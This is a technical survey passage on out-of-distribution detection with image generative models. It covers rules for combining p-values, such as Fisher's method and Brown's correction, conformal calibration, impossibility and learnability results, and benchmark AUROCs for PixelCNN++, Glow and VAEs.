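For two tests the result has a closed form. Let $q = p_1 p_2$. The combined p-value is the probability that two independent uniform numbers have a product of at most $q$. If the first number is below $q$, any second number will do. If the first is $u > q$, the second must be at most $q/u$. Therefore

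$$p_{\text{Fisher}} = q + \int_q^1 \frac{q}{u}\,du = p_1 p_2\,\big(1 - \ln(p_1 p_2)\big).$$

For p-values of 0.04 and 0.10, the product is 0.004 and the combined p-value is $0.004 \times (1 + 5.52) \approx 0.026$, which is stronger evidence than either test provides alone.

The combined p-value can also be smaller than the calibration data justify. With 999 calibration inputs, no single conformal p-value can be below 0.001. Two p-values of 0.001 combine to about 0.000015, but this figure relies on assuming that the tests are independent, because nobody has observed how often inliers are extreme on both statistics at once.

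Bergamin and colleagues cite a 1971 proof that Fisher's method is asymptotically optimal among rules for combining independent tests. The result holds as each test's sample size goes to infinity, but a detector that tests images one at a time has a sample size of one. Other rules may therefore detect some out-distributions better.

### Which evidence each rule favours

The harmonic mean of two p-values is $2p_1p_2/(p_1+p_2)$, or 0.057 for p-values of 0.04 and 0.10. It is not quite a p-value, because two independent uniform numbers have a harmonic mean of at most $h$ with probability

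$$h + \frac{h^2}{2}\ln\left(\frac{2}{h} - 1\right).$$

For $h = 0.057$, this is 0.063. Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.08. At a 5% level, only Fisher's method flags the input.

The rules differ in how much weight they give to agreement between tests. For each p-value of one test, the table gives the largest p-value the other can have for the detector to flag the input at the 5% level. The harmonic mean includes the correction above.

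| Other test's p-value | Fisher | Harmonic mean | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| the same | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.025 |

At the 0.05 level, Fisher's method can flag an input that neither test would flag alone, such as one with two p-values of 0.09. Bonferroni's rule uses only the smallest p-value and the number of tests, and the harmonic mean gives nearly the same result unless the p-values are similar. With p-values of 0.01 and 0.9, Fisher's method gives 0.051 and narrowly fails to flag the input, while Bonferroni's rule gives 0.02 and flags it.

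Only one of the two tests detects the Gaussian input at the origin. With 999 calibration inputs, its typicality p-value is 0.001 and its score p-value is 1. Fisher's method combines these into 0.008 and Bonferroni's rule into 0.002, so both flag the input at the 1% level.

The contrast between Fisher's method and Bonferroni's rule grows with the number of tests. If one of ten p-values is 0.001 and the rest are 0.5, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.16 and Bonferroni's rule gives 0.01. If all ten are 0.2, Fisher's method gives 0.04 and Bonferroni's rule gives 2, which is capped at 1.

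Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, tested this difference on image classifiers. Each layer of these networks has many channels that respond to different patterns in the image, and their method computes a p-value for every channel. They used both Fisher's method and Simes' rule, which sorts the $k$ p-values, multiplies the $i$-th smallest by $k/i$ and takes the smallest result. Simes' rule suits evidence concentrated in a few tests, as Bonferroni's rule does, and is never stricter than Bonferroni's.

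Haroush and colleagues detected 96.4% of OOD images on average, at a 5% false positive rate, by using Simes' rule to combine tests across the channels of each layer and Fisher's method to combine them across layers. Swapping the two rules lowered the detection rate to 90.1%. They infer that abnormality tends to spread through the layers but may affect only a few channels in each. They also suggest that the channels may be so strongly correlated that Fisher's method gains little from combining them.

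### Are typicality and the score statistic independent?

Bergamin and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption holds for typicality and the score statistic, based on two observations of a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST. On 3,000 validation images, the correlation between the two statistics was $-0.014$, which is indistinguishable from zero because sampling error alone would produce correlations of about 0.018 in either direction. In their plot of $X^2$ for test images, the inlier values also appear to follow the chi-squared curve with four degrees of freedom.

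A zero correlation rules out only a linear trend. Two variables can be uncorrelated even if one determines the other, as in the Gaussian model with an adjustable mean. The following calculation is new and does not come from Bergamin and colleagues.

For a single input in $D$ dimensions, this model's score statistic is $\|x\|^2$ and its typicality statistic is $\big|\|x\|^2 - D\big|/2$, so both depend only on the input's length. When $D$ is large,

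$$Z = \frac{\|x\|^2 - D}{\sqrt{2D}}$$

has almost a standard normal distribution. The score statistic rises with $Z$, and typicality is proportional to $|Z|$. Because $|Z|$ is the same for $Z = 2$ and $Z = -2$, the correlation between $Z$ and $|Z|$ is zero for an exactly normal $Z$. At $D = 3{,}072$, the slight skew of $\|x\|^2$ leaves a correlation of about 0.02.

The score p-value of an input $x$ is $v$, the share of inliers that are longer than $x$. The typicality p-value is $2v$ if $x is longer than the median inlier and $2(1-v)$ if it is shorter. At a nominal level of 5%, Fisher's method flags inputs whose two p-values multiply to at most 0.0087, since $0.0087 \times (1 - \ln 0.0087) \approx 0.05$.

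- For longer inputs the product is $2v^2$, so the detector flags those with $v \le 0.066$. These make up 6.6% of inliers.
- For shorter inputs the product is $2v(1-v)$, so it flags those with $1 - v \le 0.0044$. These make up 0.4% of inliers.

The detector therefore flags about 7.0% of inliers instead of 5%. At a nominal rate of 1% it flags about 2.6%, and at 0.1% it flags about 0.7%, seven times the intended rate. Running the same test twice and treating the results as independent gives 9.3%, 3.6% and 1.0% at the three levels. The relative error grows as the threshold becomes stricter because dependent tests are both extreme more often than independent tests would be.

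The correlation between the logarithms of the two p-values is a better check, because Fisher's method adds these logarithms. In this example it is 0.42, although the statistics themselves are almost uncorrelated.

The chi-squared plot would also show dependence of this strength. In the Gaussian example, the product of the p-values never exceeds one half, so $X^2$ is never below 1.39, whereas the chi-squared distribution has 15% of its probability below that value. The plot is therefore good evidence that the PixelCNN++ model does not behave like the Gaussian one.

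The histogram is weaker evidence about the tail, where the threshold lies. Bergamin and colleagues had 7,000 FashionMNIST test images left after setting aside the validation images. About 70 of these should exceed the 1% threshold. If the true rate were 1.3%, about 91 would, and that difference is hard to see in a histogram. The reported correlation and the plot also cover only PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST, not the other architectures or the models of natural photographs.

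### Correcting for dependence

Brown's correction, published in 1975, keeps Fisher's statistic but changes the distribution used to interpret it. Dependence leaves the average of $X^2$ at $2k$, but positive correlation between the log p-values raises its variance above the usual $4k$. Brown approximates the distribution of $X^2$ by a chi-squared variable with $k'$ degrees of freedom multiplied by a constant $c$, where

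$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X^2)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(X^2)}.$$

These values match the mean and variance of $X^2$. In the Gaussian example, the mean is 4 and the variance is 11.3 instead of 8, which gives $c \approx 1.42$ and $k' \approx 2.82$. The false positive rate falls from 7.0% to 5.2% at a nominal rate of 5%, and from 2.6% to 1.5% at a nominal rate of 1%. The remaining error is larger at 1% because two distributions with the same mean and variance can still have different tails.

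In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) use Brown's correction to combine 14 classifier-based detectors. They expect positive dependence between the detectors because, if one useful detector scores an ordinary input as trustworthy, the others probably will too.

Some rules for combining tests are valid however the tests depend on each other. Bonferroni's rule rejects when at least one of $k$ p-values falls below $\alpha/k$. Its false positive rate is at most the sum of the $k$ separate rates, which is $\alpha$. The harmonic mean of two p-values lies between the smaller one and twice the smaller one, so doubling it also gives a valid p-value under any dependence. However, the result is never below Bonferroni's p-value, which is twice the smaller one.

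The detector *p-DkNN* (2022) computes p-values at each layer of a classifier, averages them across layers and doubles the average. It then does the same across classes. For example, one such step combines p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 into 0.14.

Doubling the average p-value also gives a valid p-value under any dependence between the tests. For a threshold $a \le 1/2$, let $g(p) = \max(0,\, 2 - p/a)$. If the average p-value is at most $a$, the average of $g$ over the tests is at least 1, because $g$ is convex and decreasing. For uniform p-values, the expected value of $g$ is $2a$, so by Markov's inequality the average p-value is at most $a$ with probability at most $2a$.

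Simes' rule is exact for independent tests and remains valid under common forms of positive dependence. Multiplying its combined p-value by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ makes it valid under any dependence. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which selects which of many hypotheses to reject, rejects at least one exactly when Simes' p-value is at most $\alpha$. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) builds on this procedure to combine several scores of a single input.

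The next table gives the actual false positive rate of each rule at a nominal 5%, calculated for two tests with exact component p-values.

| Rule | Independent tests | Gaussian example | Identical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 5.0% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Fisher with Brown's correction | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Harmonic mean, uncorrected | 5.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Simes | 5.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
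| Twice the average | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

A false positive rate below 5% is safe, but a less strict threshold would detect more OOD inputs. Using twice the average p-value is especially strict when the two tests are independent, because both p-values must be small before the detector flags an input.

### Calibrating the combined value

A detector can use Fisher's formula without assuming independence if it treats $X^2$ as one more detection statistic and calibrates it. The procedure needs two sets of data:

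1. From training data or a first held-out set, estimate functions $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_k$ that turn each statistic into an approximate p-value.
2. Compute $C(x) = -2\sum_j \ln \hat p_j(x)$ for each input $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in a separate calibration set.
3. Compute $C(x)$ for the new input and turn its rank among the calibration values into a conformal p-value.

The first step fixes $C$ before the detector uses any of the calibration inputs. If the calibration inputs and a new inlier are exchangeable, their values of $C$ are too. The rank argument then bounds the false positive rate by $\alpha$, as it does for a single statistic. The proof does not depend on how the components of $C$ are related. If they are dependent, large values of $C$ are more common among the calibration inputs as well, so the threshold rises. In the Gaussian example, the detector would flag products below about 0.0046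 instead of 0.0087.

The functions $\hat p_j$ don't have to give valid p-values. Errors in them can make $C$ a worse detection statistic, but they cannot invalidate the guarantee. An estimated p-value of zero makes $C$ infinite, which is harmless because infinite values tie. The same reasoning applies to the harmonic mean, a weighted sum or any other rule chosen before calibration. The calibration-conditional adjustment of Bates and colleagues also applies to $C$, since it works for the output of any detection algorithm.

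This requires additional data, and the combined p-value can no longer be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set. Two component p-values of 0.001 give a very small combined p-value only if the calibration set is large enough to show that such pairs are rare.

Estimating the component p-values and calibrating $C$ on the same inputs can break the guarantee. Suppose a detector combines two independent statistics and uses 99 inputs for both steps, estimating each p-value as the share of those inputs with a statistic at least as large. A new input that exceeds all 99 on either statistic gets an estimated p-value of zero and an infinite $C$. No calibration input can have an infinite $C$, because each one counts toward its own share. With a 1% threshold, the detector would therefore flag at least about 2% of inliers.

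Teams with too few inliers to split into two sets can instead rank the new input together with all the inliers. For each statistic, they rank the $n+1$ inputs and divide the ranks by $n+1$. They then compute $C$ for every input and rank the results. Reordering the inputs only reorders the values of $C$, so the values are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. The ranks have to be recomputed for each new input, but the inliers' likelihoods and gradients, which take more computation, can be reused.

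### How the published schemes compare

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) combines statistics without converting them to p-values. Its method, DoSE, estimates how often each value of a statistic occurs in the training data and flags inputs with rare values. The table compares DoSE with the other schemes.

| Scheme | What it combines | Dependence allowed | Control of the false positive rate |
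|---|---|---|---|
| Bergamin and colleagues | typicality and score p-values | none | at the nominal level if the tests are independent and their p-values accurate |
| Morningstar and colleagues | three statistics for Glow, five for VAEs | none in the density model of one version; modelled jointly in the other | through a threshold set on held-out inliers |
| Haroush and colleagues | p-values of a classifier's channels and layers | any | at most $\alpha$, given a separate validation set |
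| *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | conformal p-values of several scores | positive for the basic Simes test; any with a stricter level | at most $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets, under those conditions |
| Dadalto and colleagues | p-values of 14 classifier-based detectors | any, but corrected only through the variance of $X^2$ | approximate |

For Glow, DoSE uses the log-likelihood and the two terms that sum to it, which are the log density in Glow's Gaussian space and the volume term. The two terms together separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA faces, where typicality fails, because images can have the same log-likelihood but different values for the two terms.

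One version of DoSE fits a smooth density to each statistic separately and adds the log densities. This treats the statistics as independent, but they are not. For Glow, any two of the three statistics determine the third, and for VAEs, one of the five is the difference between two others. The method therefore counts some evidence twice. This does not by itself raise the false positive rate, because DoSE sets its threshold to reject a chosen number of held-out inliers. The other version uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the joint values of all the statistics. For an exact conformal guarantee, the held-out inliers must not be used to choose the statistics or the settings of either version.

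Morningstar and colleagues first tried to identify the most informative statistic from a theoretical bound. They combined several statistics because the bound gave indistinguishable values for them. Their method, DoSE, fits densities to the statistics, so unusually small values also count as evidence that an input is OOD. In the Gaussian example, the score statistic is zero at the origin, a value that inliers practically never have, so DoSE could detect the origin from that statistic alone. Fisher's method needs typicality to detect the origin because it counts only large score statistics as evidence. Bergamin and colleagues argue that Fisher's method makes better use of statistics known to be larger for OOD inputs and does not require choosing how smooth the fitted densities should be.

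Haroush and colleagues' method is the closest to the two-set procedure. They estimate the p-values of channels and layers from training images, combine them, and rank the final value against separate validation images of one class. As printed, their algorithm can still return a p-value of zero, because it adds 1 to the count of smaller validation values rather than to the count of larger ones. The false positive rate can therefore slightly exceed $\alpha$, as with empirical p-values.

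Because the validation images are separated by class, the method must also decide which class to compare a new image with. One option is to compute a p-value for every class and flag the image only if the largest is at most $\alpha$. An inlier's largest p-value is at least as large as the one for its true class, so the false positive rate stays within $\alpha$. The other option uses only the class that the network predicts. A misclassified inlier may then look abnormal, and Haroush and colleagues bound the rate by

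$$\alpha \Pr(\text{correct prediction}) + \Pr(\text{wrong prediction}).$$

With a level of $\alpha = 5\%$ and a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the bound is 9.75%. The bound holds if the detector flags at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the correctly classified inliers.

Haroush and colleagues' main benchmark runs do not have these guarantees. To match earlier work, the researchers estimated every distribution from training images and set the threshold on in-distribution test images. They report that a valid version with held-out data gave similar detection results.

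Dadalto and colleagues object that this method ignores correlation between its component tests. This could reduce its power but does not affect its false positive rate, because the final ranking already accounts for correlation. Haroush and colleagues suggest that strong correlation between layers made their Fisher statistic more variable and weakened detection in DenseNet, a network that passes each layer's output on to many later ones. They criticise an earlier detector that combined layer p-values with classical formulas but ignored the dependence between layers, so its output was not a valid p-value. Bergamin and colleagues' use of the chi-squared distribution has the same problem wherever their two statistics are dependent.

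*Combine and Conquer* first converts each detector's output to an empirical p-value. Dadalto and colleagues prefer this to subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation because the 14 outputs also differ in skewness and number of peaks. They then estimate the mean and variance of $X^2$ from the in-distribution data already used for the p-values, and take the threshold from Brown's approximation. Reusing the data and fitting a curve to the tail each rule out an exact guarantee on the false positive rate. Ranking $X^2$ against its values on a separate calibration set would provide one.

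Replacing the threshold in this way would not change the AUROC. Dadalto and colleagues make this point about Brown's correction, which rescales the combined statistic without changing the order of the inputs.

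## What can be detected without assumptions about the out-distribution

A calibrated detector's false positive rate depends only on inliers, but its power also depends on the OOD inputs, so no amount of in-distribution data can guarantee high power. Descriptions of detectors often fail to distinguish false positive control from power. For example, Bergamin and colleagues say their combined test works "without any assumptions on the out-distribution". They need no such assumptions to compute the test or control its false positives, but they acknowledge that its power varies with the out-distribution.

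### The impossibility result

Any test that flags few inliers will miss OOD inputs that resemble the inliers it accepts. For example, a test might flag 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs. If we draw photographs from the same source and discard those the test flags, the rest follow a distribution other than $P_{\text{in}}$, but the test detects none of them.

The argument extends to tests that decide partly at random. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the test flags $x$. The average of $f$ over inliers is $\alpha$, so some inliers have $f(x) \le \alpha$. The test has power at most $\alpha$ against an out-distribution that produces only those inliers. Therefore no test can guarantee more power than its own false positive rate against every out-distribution, and flagging images at random with probability $\alpha$ achieves the same power.

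The out-distribution in this argument depends on the threshold. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that some out-distributions evade a detector at every threshold. Their result has four premises:

- The detector judges one input at a time.
- It uses a statistic $T(x)$, which may be any function of the input and may rely on perfect knowledge of $P_{\text{in}}$.
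- Knowing the value of $T$ does not always determine the input. For some range of values that inliers produce with positive probability, several different inputs share each value.
- The out-distribution may be any distribution except $P_{\text{in}}$.

To construct the out-distribution $Q$, first draw a value $t$ from the distribution of $T$ among inliers. Then draw an input from those with $T(x) = t$, but in different proportions from $P_{\text{in}}$, which the third premise makes possible. $Q$ now differs from $P_{\text{in}}$, but $T$ has the same distribution under both, so for every threshold $\tau$

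$$\Pr_{X \sim Q}\big(T(X) \ge \tau\big) = \Pr_{X \sim P_{\text{in}}}\big(T(X) \ge \tau\big).$$

The left side is the power and the right side is the false positive rate. The AUROC is therefore 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, whose density depends only on the distance from the origin. They move every draw onto a diagonal line without changing that distance. The new points look nothing like the old ones on a plot, but neither the likelihood nor the typicality statistic can tell the two sets apart. Adding more statistics doesn't avoid the problem, because a combined value such as Fisher's $X^2$ is still a single function of the input.

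Both constructions use inputs that inliers could also produce, so they do not apply to out-distributions whose support (the set of inputs a distribution can produce) is disjoint from that of the inliers. Given the inliers' exact support, a detector could flag everything outside it and catch all such OOD inputs without a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can be perfect if the supports overlap.

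The restriction to single inputs also matters, because with large enough batches from one source, some tests can detect any fixed out-distribution. At any given batch size, though, some out-distributions are still too close to $P_{\text{in}}$ for these tests to detect. Typicality and the score statistic miss some out-distributions however large the batch. Bergamin and colleagues mention that a different choice of features in the MMD would avoid this, but it would add another setting to choose.

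Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without restrictions on the out-distribution, no statistic is better than another overall. If two tests have the same false positive rate and each flags inputs that the other accepts, each has more power when the out-distribution consists of the inputs that only it flags. The exception is a test that flags everything another test does, plus some inputs that never occur among inliers, because it gains power without raising the false positive rate.

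### What each statistic favours

The Neyman–Pearson lemma makes $q(x)/p(x)$ the best statistic against a known out-distribution, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of inliers and OOD inputs. It also works in reverse: a statistic $T$ is optimal against every out-distribution of the form

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,h(T(x)),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function, because $T$ then ranks inputs in the same order as $q/p$. Such an out-distribution contains the same inputs as $P_{\text{in}}$, but those with large $T$ are more common. Choosing a statistic therefore means favouring some out-distributions over others.

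For the plain likelihood, $T = -\log p$, and taking $h(t) = e^t$ gives the uniform out-distribution against which Bishop's rule is optimal. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking inputs by density gives the highest possible AUROC against this out-distribution. The likelihood is also optimal against any other $q$ for which $q/p$ decreases as $p$ increases. For example, if the inliers follow a standard Gaussian, the likelihood is optimal against a Gaussian with the same mean and a larger variance, but it ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order if the variance is smaller.

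Images with uniformly distributed pixel values look like static, which detectors rarely need to catch. Uniformity also depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of coordinates always makes the OOD inputs uniform. This is true for an out-distribution with a positive density, because replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability under $q$, given the coordinates before it, makes the inputs uniform. But building this map requires knowing $q$, and the inliers' density in the new coordinates is $p/q$. Choosing coordinates in which the likelihood works is therefore another way of choosing an out-distribution.

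Järve and colleagues fit a diffusion model to the internal features of a trained image classifier instead of to pixels. The likelihood of these features has an AUROC of 0.869 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with about 0.52 for the pixel likelihoods of Glow and PixelCNN++ in Bergamin and colleagues' experiments. However, the method requires a network trained with class labels to provide the features.

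The typicality test is suited to out-distributions whose log-likelihoods are too high, too low or a mixture of both. In the Gaussian case, it is optimal against a suitable mixture of slightly wider and slightly narrower copies of the inlier distribution. Because it covers both sides, it has less power on each than a test for that side alone. Suppose log-likelihoods are normally distributed with the same spread for inliers and OOD inputs, and the OOD mean is two standard deviations lower. At a 5% false positive rate, the one-sided likelihood test flags 64% of the OOD inputs and the typicality test flags 52%. If the OOD mean is two standard deviations higher instead, the typicality test still flags 52%, but the one-sided test flags only about 0.01%.

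Zhang and colleagues call the choice of the typical set arbitrary. They consider long sequences of independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being 1. The all-ones sequence is the most probable but lies outside the typical set. Replacing one typical sequence with it gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so neither small size nor high probability singles out the typical set. This is a fair objection to defining in-distribution inputs as typical ones. Using typicality as a test statistic needs a different justification, namely that the OOD inputs one expects tend to have unusual likelihoods.

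For the score statistic, suppose OOD inputs come from the model after a small random change to its $P$ parameters, with mean zero and covariance $\varepsilon^2 I(\theta_0)^{-1}$. Averaging over these changes and expanding to second order gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \approx 1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\big(S(x) - P\big),$$

provided the log-likelihood has the same curvature in $\theta$ for every input. The ratio rises with $S$, so the score statistic is nearly optimal against such inputs. The raw gradient norm corresponds to changes of equal average size in every parameter. Replacing the Fisher matrix with an approximation therefore also changes which out-distributions the test favours. Nothing guarantees that a real out-distribution, such as house numbers, resembles a small change to a model of photographs.

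Fisher's method is suited to detecting OOD inputs with moderately low p-values on both tests. For example, suppose that two tests are independent and that a share $t^{0.2}$ of OOD inputs has a p-value of at most $t$ on each. The likelihood ratio then depends only on the product of the two p-values, so no other way of combining them has more power. At the 5% level, each test alone flags 55% of the OOD inputs and Fisher's method flags 75%. But if the second test is uninformative, with uniform p-values for OOD inputs as well, Fisher's method flags only 48%, fewer than the first test alone.

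Bergamin and colleagues' results on MNIST, for models trained on FashionMNIST, show both outcomes. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ (dropout) | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 |

For the last two models, typicality performs close to chance, and the combination does worse than the score statistic alone. The loss is modest, and a team that doesn't know which statistic will fail may accept it to avoid relying on the wrong one.

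### Assumptions in methods described as free of them

Some detectors compare the model's density $p$ with a second density $b$ and flag inputs for which $b(x)/p(x)$ is large. They are optimal if OOD inputs come from $b$, so the choice of $b$ is an assumption about the out-distribution, even if no OOD example is used in training. Ren and colleagues (2019) train the second model on perturbed copies of the training images, while Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) train theirs on a large collection of general images. The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues uses a compressor, which also implies a density, under which an image that compresses to $k$ bits has a probability proportional to $2^{-k}$. Simple images are the most probable under this density and random noise is among the least probable, which fits the correction's chance-level result on noise.

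The perturbed-image approach shows how much such a choice can matter. For a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* reports that the ratio raises the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.864 on MNIST and from 0.630 to 0.967 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The ratio lowers the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.546 on SVHN.

Choosing a detector's settings, such as its noise level, can also introduce assumptions about the out-distribution. A team without OOD examples might tune on a proxy, such as its own images rotated by 90 degrees. This selects the settings that best detect rotation, which may not be the ones that best detect unfamiliar objects.

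Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how well training on one kind of OOD input carries over to others. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, OOD class. It labelled bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the inlier classes.

They found the same problem with settings tuned on a benchmark. Their detector measured distances between features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Keeping only the features most useful for one OOD dataset improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on others. Reporting results only for the datasets used in tuning would hide this decline. Barkley and colleagues chose their noise level on SVHN and CelebA, so it also relies on those datasets being representative.

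### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make the broader criticism that most detectors measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. They mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers. A classifier that separates cats from dogs needs only the features that distinguish the two, and an airplane may share those features. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, because the network gave cats and dogs similar features. Detectors that flag uncertain classifications can wrongly flag a familiar kind of photograph if it shows several objects, because that also makes the classifier uncertain.

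These two arguments do not carry over directly to generative models, which model the whole image and choose between no classes. Li and colleagues have a separate argument for them. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}.$$

A generative model supplies only $p$, which does not determine this probability, so a more accurate model can be a worse detector. In their example, inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. With the correct model, the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.855, because large negative values also get low likelihoods. Moving the model's mean far below zero makes it fit the inliers very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the highest possible, because larger values then get lower likelihoods.

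Similar reversals occur with image data. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features, and detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with higher likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and partly trained a second Glow on its samples. The true model detected CelebA images with an AUROC of 0.96, and the partly trained copy with 0.98.

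The theoretical argument depends on overlap between inliers and OOD inputs. If they never overlap, a perfect $p$ is zero on every OOD input, and the likelihood separates the two completely. Zhang and colleagues attribute the likelihood's failure to misestimation. They think CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, but concede that this assumption is untestable.

The criticism undermines the expectation that better generative models will automatically give more detection power. It does not affect false positive control, which does not involve $q$.

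### What can be learned from inliers alone

Learning theorists ask when an algorithm that sees only inliers can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on a mixture of inliers and OOD inputs. Their results cover any such algorithm, including those that use generative models. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems and gives conditions under which learning is possible.

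Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learning, where one sample size must suffice for every inlier distribution under consideration, from non-uniform learning, where the sample size can depend on the distribution. The table summarises what they prove for real-valued inputs.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
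|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | impossible in general | impossible in general |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | possible | possible if the inliers' support also has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | possible | possible if the inliers' support also has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, and the inliers' support is convex (two or more dimensions) | impossible in general | impossible in general |
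| The same, and the inliers have a density | possible | impossible in general |

The first row shows that disjoint supports make perfect detection possible only if the supports are known in advance. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting everything gives an error of 10%. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can guarantee an expected error below $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$ for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports.

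If the supports are more than a distance $r$ apart, a detector can simply accept every input within $r$ of a training example and flag the rest. No OOD input can lie that close to an inlier, so the detector catches all of them, and its false positive rate falls as the training examples cover more of the inliers' support. Its guarantee is therefore on power, not on the false positive rate as in a calibrated test. That coverage can take an enormous number of examples. If inliers filled a ball of radius $2r$ in 3,072 dimensions evenly, covering half of it would take at least $2^{3071}$. Real images occupy a far smaller part of pixel space, but the theorem does not give the number of examples they would need.

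When the inliers' density is smooth, Bishop's rule is to estimate it and accept the regions where it is high enough. This works because the true density is zero wherever OOD inputs occur, so it must be low nearby. The argument fails for a model that assigns high densities to OOD inputs such as house numbers, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such a model.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) treats OOD detection as learning a region from examples inside it. Suppose the inliers' region belongs to a known class. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that uniform learning is possible exactly when the intersections of finitely many regions from the class have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the regions can divide into inside and outside in every possible way. Intervals on a line meet the condition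 because their intersections are also intervals. Half-planes do not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a stricter condition applies if the detector's accepted region must also belong to the class.

Half-planes fail, for example, when the inliers are spread evenly over a million points on a circle and all OOD inputs fall on one other point of the circle. A straight line separates that point from the others, so the assumption holds. But a detector given a thousand inliers must accept nearly all the unseen points to avoid false alarms, and it cannot distinguish the OOD point from the rest of them.

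### How arbitrary are real OOD inputs?

These impossibility results concern the worst case, and real OOD inputs may be much easier to detect. The proofs use contrived out-distributions, for example one made by removing exactly the photographs that a particular detector flags. We have no reason to expect a faulty camera or an unfamiliar skin condition to produce such a pattern. Fang notes that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed on benchmarks because the data have favourable properties, such as a clear distance between inliers and OOD inputs, and because the samples are closer to an average case than to the worst one.

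This is a good reason not to infer from the theorems that detection is hopeless. But it doesn't show that any particular statistic is reliable, because one can fail even on ordinary datasets, which nobody designed to evade detection as an attacker could. The plain likelihood fails on house numbers, and typicality under PixelCNN fails on NotMNIST letters. *GradPCA* (2025) reports that, for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a detector based on distance to the nearest class has an AUROC of 0.919 on textures but only 0.233 on photographs of plants and animals.

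A team that expects specific changes, such as a new camera or a different part of the body, can use them to choose a statistic and measure its power on examples. If the team chooses the statistic before the final calibration, the false positive guarantee holds even when its expectations are wrong.

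## How well the tests detect OOD inputs in experiments

Power depends on the out-distribution, so detectors have to be tested on particular datasets. The main test of combining typicality with the score statistic is the 2022 experiment by Bergamin and colleagues. They trained five models on FashionMNIST and five on CIFAR-10. Each group has two PixelCNN++ models, two Glow models and one hierarchical VAE. One Glow model used the optimiser Adam and the other used RMSProp. On FashionMNIST, only one PixelCNN++ used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, they trained one PixelCNN++ themselves and downloaded the other. The two versions of each model have almost the same likelihood on test images, so any difference in detection comes from training details that barely affect that likelihood.

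In these experiments, DoSE uses the same two statistics as Fisher's method, so the two methods differ only in how they combine them. The table shows AUROCs for single images, with one model of each type per dataset pair.

| Training data and OOD data | Model | Likelihood | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++ (dropout) | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
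| | Glow (Adam) | 0.122 | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.262 | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++ (downloaded) | 0.157 | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
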